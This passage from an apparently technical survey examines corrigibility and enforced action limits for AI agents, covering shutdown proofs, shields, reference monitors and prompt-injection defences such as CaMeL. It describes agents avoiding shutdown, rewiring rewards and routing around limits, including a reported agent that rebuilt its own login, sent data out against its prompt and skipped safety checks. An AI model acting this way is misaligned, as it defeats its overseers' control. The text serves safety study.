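- A "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some catastrophic states have positive rewards.

The proof is short. The agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero. It rewires its reward whenever it can, because rewiring is worth more than doing its task. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, doing the task is worth at most 10 points, while rewiring is worth about 19 or more. The agent will also go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows.

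Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to rewire, because rewiring produces nothing it currently values. Soares and colleagues consider this kind of agent and worry that it will protect its goals from its programmers. They also let the designer choose the value of shutdown, which Nayebi's proposition fixes at zero. The proposition doesn't cover designs that change either assumption, so the claim in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* doesn't have to contradict it.

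### Five goals with unequal weights

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five goals, each with its own weight. The example weights in the table satisfy the paper's requirements when the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the caution penalty is 0 or 1.

| Goal | Score in each round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | α₁ = 7 |
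| Switch access | Minus the change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | α₂ = 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 4 |
| Caution | Minus a measure of how far the agent changes what could be achieved afterwards, called attainable utility preservation | α₄ = 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The agent maximises the weighted sum. Three margins, which must all be positive, keep the weights far enough apart for the safety goals to take priority:

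- Waiting over acting: Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Truth over lying: Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Low impact over high impact: Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅

Here c is the nonzero caution penalty closest to zero. The example weights give margins of 1, 3 and 1. If the caution goal could register an impact as small as 0.01, α₄ would have to be more than 200 times Bα₅.

Theorem 1 proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task. The proof compares the worst case for waiting with the best case for acting without approval. With the example weights, an agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and one that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting always scores higher.

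Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent earns its deference points no matter who reviews its actions, so the theorem holds even if the reviewer is careless. But the agent can still do harm. In Nayebi's counterexample, it meets every condition that applies in a single round, yet a reviewer who approves everything lets through an action worth −2 when shutdown would have been worth −1. The agent also has to ask before every action.

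Theorem 2 allows for errors. The chance of an unapproved action, a lie or an avoidable impact in one round is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

With the example weights and both errors at 0.001, this is about 1.2%. The paper's abstract refers to goals learned to a given mean-squared error, but the model error in the theorem is the largest error on any possible history, so a small average error is not enough. A learned goal can be accurate on average and still badly wrong in the rare cases that an optimising agent seeks out.

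The weighted sum also remains a single number. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result, but the theorems don't cover the rewire action that the result depends on. In the example, the best ordinary round scores 7 + 4 + 1 = 12, so rewiring would score more than 24 per round. The proof of the many-round theorem assumes that no round can score more than 20, the sum of all the weights when B is 1. Nayebi suggests counting changes to the agent's values among the impacts that the caution goal penalises, but a large enough rewired reward would outweigh that penalty.

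### Why the guarantee fails over long horizons

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds with a discount factor γ. Suppose the agent acts without approval in one round, and we change that action to waiting. The agent gains at least Δ₁ in that round, but every later round may also turn out differently. Each later score lies between −B_max and B_max, where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The agent could therefore lose up to 2B_max in each later round, which adds up to

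2B_max(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

The theorem requires all three margins to exceed this amount. Nayebi keeps this condition in the February 2026 version, and it rules out nearly all planning. Since |c| is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition on Δ₃ therefore requires

α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9.

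Combining the margins lowers the limit further. Let m be the smallest of the three margins. Then α₂, α₃ and α₄ are all greater than m, and the formula for Δ₁ implies that α₁ is greater than 2m. B_max is therefore more than 5m, and m can exceed 10m × γ/(1 − γ) only if γ is below 1/11. At γ = 1/11, the effective horizon is 1.1 steps, and a reward two steps away keeps less than 1% of its value. The example weights require an even lower γ, below 1/41.

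An appendix to the 2025 version puts the limit as high as 1/3. Nayebi gets this figure by raising α₄ until Δ₃ is large enough, without counting how B_max changes when the three weights that must stay above α₄ are raised too. For larger discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps every score between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K, but the later rounds can still differ by 2K × γ/(1 − γ), so clipping can't make this argument work for γ of 1/2 or more.

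Even when the condition holds, the bounds give little information beyond a few steps. The theorem multiplies the agent's errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. A smaller discount factor γ makes this multiplier larger, so the lowest multiplier the theorem allows is the one at γ = 1/11. Theorem 3 also includes a "control meter", which rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. If the agent commits no breach, the chance that the meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T).

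| Rounds | Lowest multiplier on the errors | Bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 12 | 82% |
| 5 | 16,105 | 92% |
| 10 | 2.6 billion | 96% |
| 100 | About 10¹⁰³ | 99.6% |

At γ = 0.1, just outside the permitted range, the multiplier for 10 rounds would be 1.1 billion. The theorem's third part, which guarantees that people will be better off than with immediate shutdown, applies only if the expected task score in every safe round is at least B. Since B is also the highest possible score, every safe round would have to achieve the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

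A better proof might improve these numbers, but it would not remove the whole problem. With the example weights, an agent that disables the switch without approval loses at most 22 points on the safety goals: 14 for deference, 5 for switch access and 3 for caution. Suppose the operators are about to switch the agent off, which would end the 7 points it earns for deference in each round and leave the rest of its score unchanged. Those future points are worth 0.7 at γ = 1/11 and 63 at γ = 0.9. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore disables the switch to keep earning points for deference. A designer could keep awarding the points after shutdown, but that brings back the problem of setting the value of shutdown correctly.

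The single-round theorems still hold, because they don't involve discounting. If an agent's safety goals covered only the current round, the theorems would apply in every round, and its total chance of failure would be at most T times the single-round bound. In the example, that is about 12% over 10 rounds. The huge multiplier also disappears if we measure the planning error afresh in each round. In Theorem 3, it is measured once, from the start, when a breach in the tenth round counts for almost nothing.

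The bound on loss of control can be improved too. Nayebi's proof assumes that the meter isn't expected to rise while the agent behaves well. If the meter also can't fall below zero, then by a standard inequality, the chance that it ever passes a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. A meter that starts at 0.01 then has at most a 1.1% chance of ever passing 0.9, however many rounds there are.

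### Is a strict priority a goal or a limit?

Nayebi describes the higher goals as imposing "hard constraints" before the agent considers the task. They aren't enforced limits, because the agent's choice can change when the action stays the same and only its expected gain changes. The higher goals take priority only while the task score stays within its range. If a fault in the learned task goal scores an action at 50 instead of 1, the agent will take it without approval, because 50 points outweigh the 22 it can lose on the safety goals.

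Parts of the design are closer to architecture than to objective design. Separate code could keep the task score in range by clipping it before the agent sees it. Nayebi meets the condition on successors by defining the action that creates a new agent so that the action also copies all five goals into that agent. If the agent can create new agents only through that action, software enforces the condition whatever the agent prefers. If it can also write and run its own programs, the theorem doesn't cover what it might build.

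An agent that plans far ahead for its task but judges safety one round at a time would also look more like a filter followed by an optimiser, because it would first discard every action that failed a safety goal and then choose among the rest. Whether that counted as an enforced limit would depend on who controlled the scoring of the safety goals. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi proposed scoring them with signals from the language model itself, such as the probability it assigns to a stop token, so the agent's own training would shape the scores. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in that version, but in the 2026 version calls it a formal solution and says it isn't ready to use with current language models.

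### Agents without a preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley keeps the aim of utility indifference but drops the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. An indifferent agent values stopping and continuing equally, so a one-point bonus for continuing makes it prefer to continue. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two options and still have none after one improves. Similarly, someone torn between careers in medicine and music often stays torn after the hospital offers slightly more pay.

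Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). With some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a short run is worth 10 points, a long run is worth 100, and each is equally likely. Interfering with the switch loses the agent 1 point in either case but raises the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary maximiser interferes because this raises its expected score from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because interfering would get it 9 instead of 10 in a short run and 99 instead of 100 in a long one.

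Giving an agent no preference about how long its run lasts works whatever the agent wants within a run of a given length, even if it wants paperclips. Thornley argues that such a simple property should be easier to train than full agreement with human values. The training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Because the agent can't see its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose the length at random, which is how Thornley defines having no preference. In 2025, Thornley and coauthors found that the method worked on simple reinforcement learning agents.

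The argument holds only if interfering with the switch leaves the agent worse off in some way. If a plan improved both short-run and long-run results by 1 point and happened to make the switch less reliable, the agent would choose it. Like the agent in the utility indifference example, an agent trained this way has no reason of its own to spend a second making new equipment obey the stop command, so it would need some other reason to maintain its switch.

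Incomplete preferences can also expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with lexicographic priorities. The paper treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, and requires that blocking a requested shutdown or causing an unwanted one always be an inferior choice.

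### Agents whose main goal is to be switched off

A more radical proposal drops the condition that the agent must not seek shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops an idea that Goldstein and Robinson, among others, had discussed earlier. The agent's primary goal is to be switched off, and its makers deliberately make this hard. A weak agent can't reach the switch, so it works on its secondary goal or earns its shutdown by finishing tasks. An agent that becomes dangerously capable reaches the switch and turns itself off.

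Conitzer suggests placing the agent inside two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments), with the switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it. For example, visiting a certain public website might shut the agent down immediately. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access would then have no reason to use it for anything else. An agent may want to avoid ordinary tripwires, which detect signs of danger, but this agent wants to trigger them.

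The main hazard is that the agent may pursue shutdown by the wrong means. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent which values shutdown too highly might do harm on purpose to make people press the button. Conitzer adds that it might destroy far more than itself, or first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay shutdown while it rearranged the world to make success more certain. Telling the agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly" would help only if it understood those words as people do.

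The inner sandbox also needs an exit for every dangerous ability, including the ability to manipulate people through ordinary conversation. The makers have to list those abilities in advance, just as the utility has to list the files its agent must not edit. If they miss one, an agent could acquire it without gaining access to the switch, and might then use it to get itself switched off by other means.

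Human behaviour could defeat the scheme too. A company whose agent kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, until the sandbox no longer gave any warning. People might also depend on an agent for years before it escaped, and its shutdown could then be a disaster. Conitzer presents the goal as a failsafe to add to other safety methods, and accepts that in general nobody can prove that adding it does no harm.

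### Keeping the ability to learn from correction

An agent can let people correct it and still fail to change. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider agents that modify how they learn. They call such an agent teachable if, after any changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still learn from corrections and apply them to new situations.

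An agent might lose its ability to accept correction even if it doesn't intend to resist anyone. If it simplified its internal model to improve its score, it could lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction about consent or deception. It could give less weight to human feedback while continuing to learn from task rewards. It could also start judging changes to itself by a rule that rejects any change making it easier to correct. In each case it might still pass its usual tests.

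Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on an artificial classification task. They trained one model to a fixed budget and another to more than twice that budget. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5% respectively. They then gave both models the same limited correction and measured the improvement on held-out examples. The model trained for longer improved by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the other.

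That is a fall of about 12%, but the spread in each result was more than five times the difference between them. Neither model modified itself, so the experiment shows at most that extra training can make a model slightly harder to correct. Wang and colleagues call it a toy example. They also cite earlier research in which neural networks that kept learning gradually lost their ability to learn from new experience.

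Wang and colleagues' remedy is a gate that accepts a change to the agent only if it performs at least as well as before and remains sufficiently teachable. Before each change takes effect, a test could apply a fixed set of corrections to a copy of the modified agent and measure how much its behaviour changes. As with any enforced limit, the agent must not be able to tamper with the gate, and Wang and colleagues suggest using protected hardware or an external approval system.

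## How enforced action limits work and what they guarantee

Wang and colleagues use their gate to screen changes to the agent itself, but most enforced limits screen an agent's ordinary actions. These limits differ mainly in how far ahead they check. The simplest compare an action with a list. Some predict the action's immediate effect, and others calculate whether it could make a breach unavoidable many steps later. Permission systems for software agents usually don't look ahead, but the best of them run where the agent can't reach them.

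### Checking one step ahead

An action mask deletes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it picks one. Suppose the grid agent's policy gives a 70% chance to loosening a threshold, 20% to scheduling a repair and 10% to doing nothing. The mask sets the first to zero and rescales the others, so the agent schedules a repair two-thirds of the time and otherwise does nothing. It cannot loosen a threshold, however large the reward for doing so. A fixed mask works well when the designer wants to forbid the action itself, but it doesn't help when an action is harmless today and disastrous next month.

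Agents that steer machines choose from a continuous range of forces or speeds, which nobody can list. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, gave such agents a safety layer. It predicts how an action will change some measured quantity, and if the result would pass a limit, it moves the action by the smallest amount that keeps within the limit. The prediction is the current value c plus g times the action a. A small neural network, trained beforehand on logged data, supplies the sensitivity g for the current state. With C as the limit, the corrected action is

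a − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

Suppose a transformer is at 88 degrees, its limit is 90, and each extra megawatt of load adds half a degree. The agent requests 6 extra megawatts, which would raise the temperature to 91. Here λ is (3 + 88 − 90)/0.25 = 4, so the layer cuts the request to 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 megawatts, and the transformer reaches exactly 90 degrees.

Dalal and colleagues' experiments, now mainly of historical interest, compared this method directly with a penalty. In four simulated tasks, an agent had to steer a ball or a spaceship without leaving a safe region. They trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Over 10 training runs on each task, the agent with the safety layer never broke a limit. They also trained agents with a penalty for coming near the boundary, testing six distances at which the penalty began. At every distance,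 a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best distance differed from task to task. In the two spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach its target.

A larger penalty might have worked. Dalal and colleagues tried only one size of penalty for each type of task, on the same scale as the task's reward, and the formula in *ROSARL* can give a much larger one. Dalal and colleagues' more general point is that an agent learns from a penalty only by incurring it, so a penalty can't prevent violations while the agent is still learning.

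The layer assumes that the measured quantities change smoothly, that the agent is close to only one limit at a time, and that it can avoid violating a limit within a few steps at most. A moving spaceship can't stop at once, so Dalal and colleagues made the corrections start while the ship was still 5% of the corridor's width from the wall, a margin that would need to be wider for a heavier ship.

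Control barrier functions, a standard tool in control engineering, build momentum into the measure of safety. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. The controller may take an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. The margin h can then shrink by at most a fraction α at each step, so it never falls below zero.

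For a car approaching a wall, a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the car is 50 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 10 metres. With α at 0.2, h must be at least 8 metres one second later. At constant speed, h would fall to −10 metres, and with half-strength braking it would fall to 0.6, so the controller rules out both. Braking at 4.5 metres per second squared would leave h at 8.2 metres, which is enough.

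The guarantee lasts for any number of steps, provided that some available action always meets the condition. The car always has such an action, because full braking leaves h unchanged. The difficulty is finding a suitable h. There is a textbook formula for a car's stopping distance, but there may be no equivalent for a power grid or a company's finances.

### How a shield looks ahead

A shield calculates the safe region from a model, so the engineer doesn't have to guess a formula for it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the standard method:

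1. The designer writes the safety rule as an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state at the first breach.
2. The designer builds a coarse model of the environment. It can leave out detail and probabilities, but it must include everything relevant that the environment might do.
3. Software combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action.
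4. The software starts with all the states that don't break the rule. It removes any state from which the environment could leave the agent with no action that is sure to stay in the set, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. From every state that remains, the agent can keep the rule forever.
5. While the agent runs, the shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in that remaining set.

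Suppose an agent has 100 to spend and no income, and its balance must never fall below zero. It can sign a four-month contract at 30 a month that it can't cancel. A rule that checks only today's balance allows the contract, because 100 covers the first payment. The balance then falls to 70, 40 and 10, and in the fourth month to −20, which the agent can't prevent once it has signed.

For the shield, a state consists of the balance and the number of payments still due. Step 4 removes the doomed states in four passes.

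| Pass | States the software removes |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one payment due and a balance below 30 |
| 2 | At least two payments due and a balance below 60 |
| 3 | At least three payments due and a balance below 90 |
| 4 | Four payments due and a balance below 120 |

Signing leads to a state with four payments due and a balance of 100. The fourth pass removes that state, so the shield forbids the contract. It permits a three-month contract at the same monthly price, but then stops the agent from spending more than 10 on anything else. If the agent could cancel the four-month contract free of charge after three payments, the shield would permit that contract too, because the agent would still have a way to keep the rule.

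An accountant would reach the same answer by setting aside money for future bills. The method is more useful when several rules interact. Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add another 6. This limit follows from the rule and the model, so the designer didn't have to work it out. The game for this example has 602 states, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

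A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. When it acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions and so works as a mask that changes with the situation. A shield that acts after the choice lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This second arrangement also works with a trained agent whose parameters are fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

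In a test with a simulated car, the shielded agent learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In a small grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe moves never matched the shielded agent's top score. These were simple tasks, and the grid-world shields had exact models.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the agent receives the ordinary reward for whatever action the shield substitutes, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing unsafe proposals, but note that the trained agent may still make them.

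### What the guarantee covers

The shield keeps the agent within the set of states from which it can always keep the rule. The agent starts in this set, and every permitted action leads to another state in it, whatever the environment does within the model. No state in the set breaks the rule, so the agent never breaks it, however long it runs. Every state in the set also has at least one permitted action, so the agent always has a move.

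The proof doesn't depend on the agent's rewards or discount factor, so the guarantee is the same for an agent with a perfect objective, a random one, or one that gives a very large reward for a breach. This is the main advantage of enforced limits over a penalty, whose required size depends on how much the agent could gain and how far ahead it looks.

Unlike most of the guarantees discussed so far, a shield's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of steps grows. It holds if the model is right and every action passes through the check. If there is a 1% chance that either condition fails at some point in the run, the chance of a breach is at most 1%, however many steps the run has. But that 1% must cover the whole run, and an engineer should be less confident that both conditions will hold for a year than for an hour.

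Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule can be broken only after the environment does something the model excludes. Their construction counts any such event as a win for the agent, since no shield can plan for events outside its model, and the shield permits every action from then on. A cautious designer would add a fallback, such as halting the agent the first time this happens.

The shield also interferes as little as the model allows. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a breach. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield blocks more actions. If the agent with 100 to spend had a 99% chance of receiving another 50 before the fourth payment, this shield would still forbid the contract, because the money might not come.

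### Shields that allow some risk

Few real environments let an agent avoid every risk, so researchers have built probabilistic shields, which permit an action if the chance of a breach is low enough. Building one requires the probabilities of possible events as well as a list of them. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues had an agent estimate these probabilities while it learned its task, and rebuilt the shield from the improved estimates every 1,000 episodes.

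In "crossroads", one of the tests Brorholt and colleagues ran, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state, and the test is designed so that this risk comes late. In another test, "gravity", the agent gets rewards for visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that can pull it in. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the shield calculated and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

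| Shield's lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

On the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than none. The agent without a shield took the dangerous road despite a strong penalty for unsafe episodes. The four-month contract has the same structure, since a shield with only a three-month lookahead would calculate a balance of 10 and allow the contract.

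Enforcing safety reduced the reward considerably in both tests. In the gravity test, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. Estimating the probabilities therefore accounted for about half of the reward lost with a 100-step lookahead. The guarantee also didn't cover training, because the agent chose 5% of its actions at random from all those available, including ones the shield would have blocked. Without these random actions, the agent tended to settle on the first route the shield allowed and miss better ones.

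Once a shield accepts some risk, the total risk again depends on the number of steps. Many probabilistic shields allow any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action available at that moment. They keep no record of risks already taken, so many small permitted risks can add up to a large one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a shield of this kind on an agent that managed a device's power. The designers' limit on the total risk was 1%, but the shield allowed every action the agent proposed and left it with a 47.9% chance of failure.

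Keeping a record of past risks helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that it can't fully solve the problem. A shield that tolerates no risk can be both safe and fully permissive, meaning it never interferes with an agent that already keeps the rule. But for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments where no shield can be both.

Suppose a coin toss assigns the grid agent one of two repairs. Each has a shortcut that is certain to cause a blackout, and the limit on the risk of a blackout is 50%. An agent that would take the shortcut in only one of the repairs is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to cause a blackout. If the agent is assigned the first repair and tries to take the shortcut, the shield can't determine whether it would also have taken the shortcut in the second. Blocking the shortcut may therefore interfere with an agent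 that meets the limit, but permitting both shortcuts means the risk can reach 100%.

Deciding in advance which risks to permit avoids this problem. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. After each run, software reviews the choices the shield blocked and adds a choice to the permitted list only if even the worst agent, exploiting the whole expanded list, would stay within the limit. The update must wait until the run ends, because if the software updated the list right after the coin toss, it would permit the shortcut in whichever repair had come up, and the agent could cause a blackout every time.

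With a limit of 20%, this method gave the following results for agents trained to maximise reward and ignore safety.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by a zero-risk shield | Choices allowed by the new shield | Risk with the new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
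| Drone delivery, large map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 19.7% |

The corridor agent already met the limit without any shield, yet the zero-risk shield blocked 98% of its choices. The new shield removed most of this unnecessary blocking, but its limit applies to a single run, so the risk builds up over many runs. The method also assumes a complete model with correct probabilities. The largest model in these tests had 87,000 states.

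### Reference monitors for software agents

Nobody has a model of that kind for an agent that reads email, writes code and calls other companies' services. Limits on such agents therefore rely on an older idea from computer security, the reference monitor, a component through which every request for a protected resource must pass. It has to meet three criteria:

- The system invokes it for every request.
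- Nothing the agent does can alter or disable it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

The shield's guarantee also depends on the first two conditions. The third gives people reason to believe that the component meets the other two. People can fully inspect an access rule of a few lines, but not a language model that judges requests. A monitor guarantees less than a shield does. It ensures only that a request that breaks the written rules won't go through. For example, a monitor that checks each payment against today's balance would approve the four-month contract.

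Besanson treats the checks in *SARC* as reference monitors placed around the agent's loop. Strict rules are checked before or during an action, while softer ones, such as spending targets, can be checked afterwards. When Besanson added errors to the checks in the simulated purchasing task, the agent broke more strict rules as the error rate rose.

To meet the first criterion, Brooker restricts the network so that the agent's environment can send data only to the gateway that checks its requests. He notes that the tools behind the gateway must also be sound, because the agent might otherwise use a permitted tool to cause effects that the tool's makers didn't intend.

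Much current work on enforced action limits concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two language models. A "privileged" model receives only the user's request and turns it into a small program. A "quarantined" model processes the untrusted material but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

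Suppose an engineer asks the grid agent to send a maintenance report to the contractor named in yesterday's minutes, and someone has planted a false address in the minutes. The quarantined model may well pick out the false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, and a policy can forbid sending internal reports to such addresses. The policy would also stop the report from reaching the real contractor if the minutes were the only source for the address, so this type of limit can make the agent less useful.

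*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than methods that only change the prompt, such as repeating the user's instructions after the untrusted text. These tests involve an outside attacker. If the privileged model itself writes a harmful program, separating the two models doesn't help, and safety depends entirely on the policies at the tool calls.

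*Progent* (2025) concentrates on those policies. Developers write rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its details, and can specify what happens when a rule blocks a call. A utility could let its agent read any sensor and schedule repairs below a certain price, but forbid it from writing to the threshold settings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on people writing correct and complete rules, which is error-prone. The rules also don't cover harmful text the agent produces without calling a tool.

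A language model can reduce the work by writing the rules for each request and revising them as results come in. This makes the limit less independent. If a tool returns a document with hidden instructions, the model that revises the rules may read them and loosen the restrictions. Rules that people fix in advance don't have this weakness, but they can't adapt to unforeseen tasks.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

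*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Microsoft, August 2026) describes a year of running the Azure SRE Agent. The agent has access to live cloud systems, where it investigates faults in customers' services and can repair them. Four incidents led Microsoft to redesign it, and none of them involved an attacker.

| What the agent did | What made it possible | Microsoft's response |
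|---|---|---|
| Its access token for GitHub expired, so it read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it | The agent could read the files of the software that controlled it | The agent's code and tools run in a separate virtual machine |
| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free public website | The prompt forbade this, but the network allowed it | The network blocks every destination that isn't on a list |
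| It found a customer's password, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | Raw tool output went straight to the model | A filter removes secrets first (in internal trials) |
| It shut down a machine after three of five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed | It used a route that the approval rules didn't cover | Every change needs human approval |

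The first incident violated the second criterion for a reference monitor because the agent had rebuilt part of the system meant to control it. The last incident violated the first criterion because the action never reached the approval check. The agent's intentions seem to have been good throughout. In the third incident, it even wrote itself a rule, but by then the password was in places where nobody would think to look.

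The redesigned agent can use credentials without holding them. When a tool in the virtual machine needs to log in, it receives a meaningless token. A proxy outside the machine exchanges the token for a real credential, but only for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation, after which the token stops working. The agent therefore has no real credential to steal or store. Its permissions also depend on who is asking, so a junior employee can't use it to do what only an administrator may do.

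Microsoft's agent can currently read data freely, but it needs a person to approve each change and can't delete anything. Microsoft regards this as safe but wasteful, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. The company is building a separate guard that will score each action by what it does, what it affects, and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions could then go ahead without a person's approval. This guard would be harder to verify than a rule against deletion because it has to judge evidence, and Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

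Microsoft sells the product, and its account gives no figures for how many harmful actions the limits have stopped or how many useful ones they have delayed. Microsoft does disclose two faults it recently found. The agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different channel that bypassed the checks, and an external tool server could extend what it offered without notice after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft has closed both gaps, but each new tool or channel must go through the same checks.

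## Where action limits fail: permitted steps to harm and unforeseen cases

Closing gaps like the two Microsoft found removes some routes to an unwanted result but doesn't change the agent's objective. If the objective still favours that result, the agent searches for the best remaining route to it. People also have to specify the limits, which critics argue can be as hard as specifying a good objective.

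### The nearest permitted route

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, it plans to do so, and its programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. It then turns to cocaine. The programmers penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers developing a new one. After several more patches it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

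The programmers in the story use penalties, but a ban enforced from outside has the same weakness if it covers only particular actions. Suppose the utility's agent can pay suppliers, and a permission system rejects any payment above 10,000. The agent's score would rise if a contractor received 12,000 for extra work. The system rejects a single payment of 12,000 but accepts two of 6,000. The utility set the cap so that a person would review every large commitment, but nobody has reviewed this one. The agent arrived at the split payment by ranking the permitted plans by score, without attacking the permission system.

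Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. First, the agent must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also favours similar plans. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all of those plans. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is secure because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the agent's objective must not fully capture what people value, because an agent that fully shared the utility's aims would have no use for the loophole.

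The chance of leaving a route open grows with the number of routes. Suppose 20 routes lead to the same result, and the designers have an independent 95% chance of blocking each one. There is a 64% chance that they leave at least one open, and an agent that checks all 20 will find it. To cut that chance to 1%, the designers would need a 99.95% chance of blocking each route.

Yudkowsky compares this to people responding to a new law by adopting the closest practice it still allows. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, read-only tests left a similar gap, because agents could not edit the tests but could still write code that recognised them.

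In the comments on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that patching an explicit goal in this way looks doomed, but doubts that reasonable developers would try it. He expects them to avoid maximising any objective they have written down. Yudkowsky replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options even if their designers start from a different idea. They disagree about which agents people will build. For any particular agent, the pressure on its limits depends on how hard it searches and how often its objective favours something the limits forbid, so a better objective makes the same limits safer.

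### Learning to work around a filter

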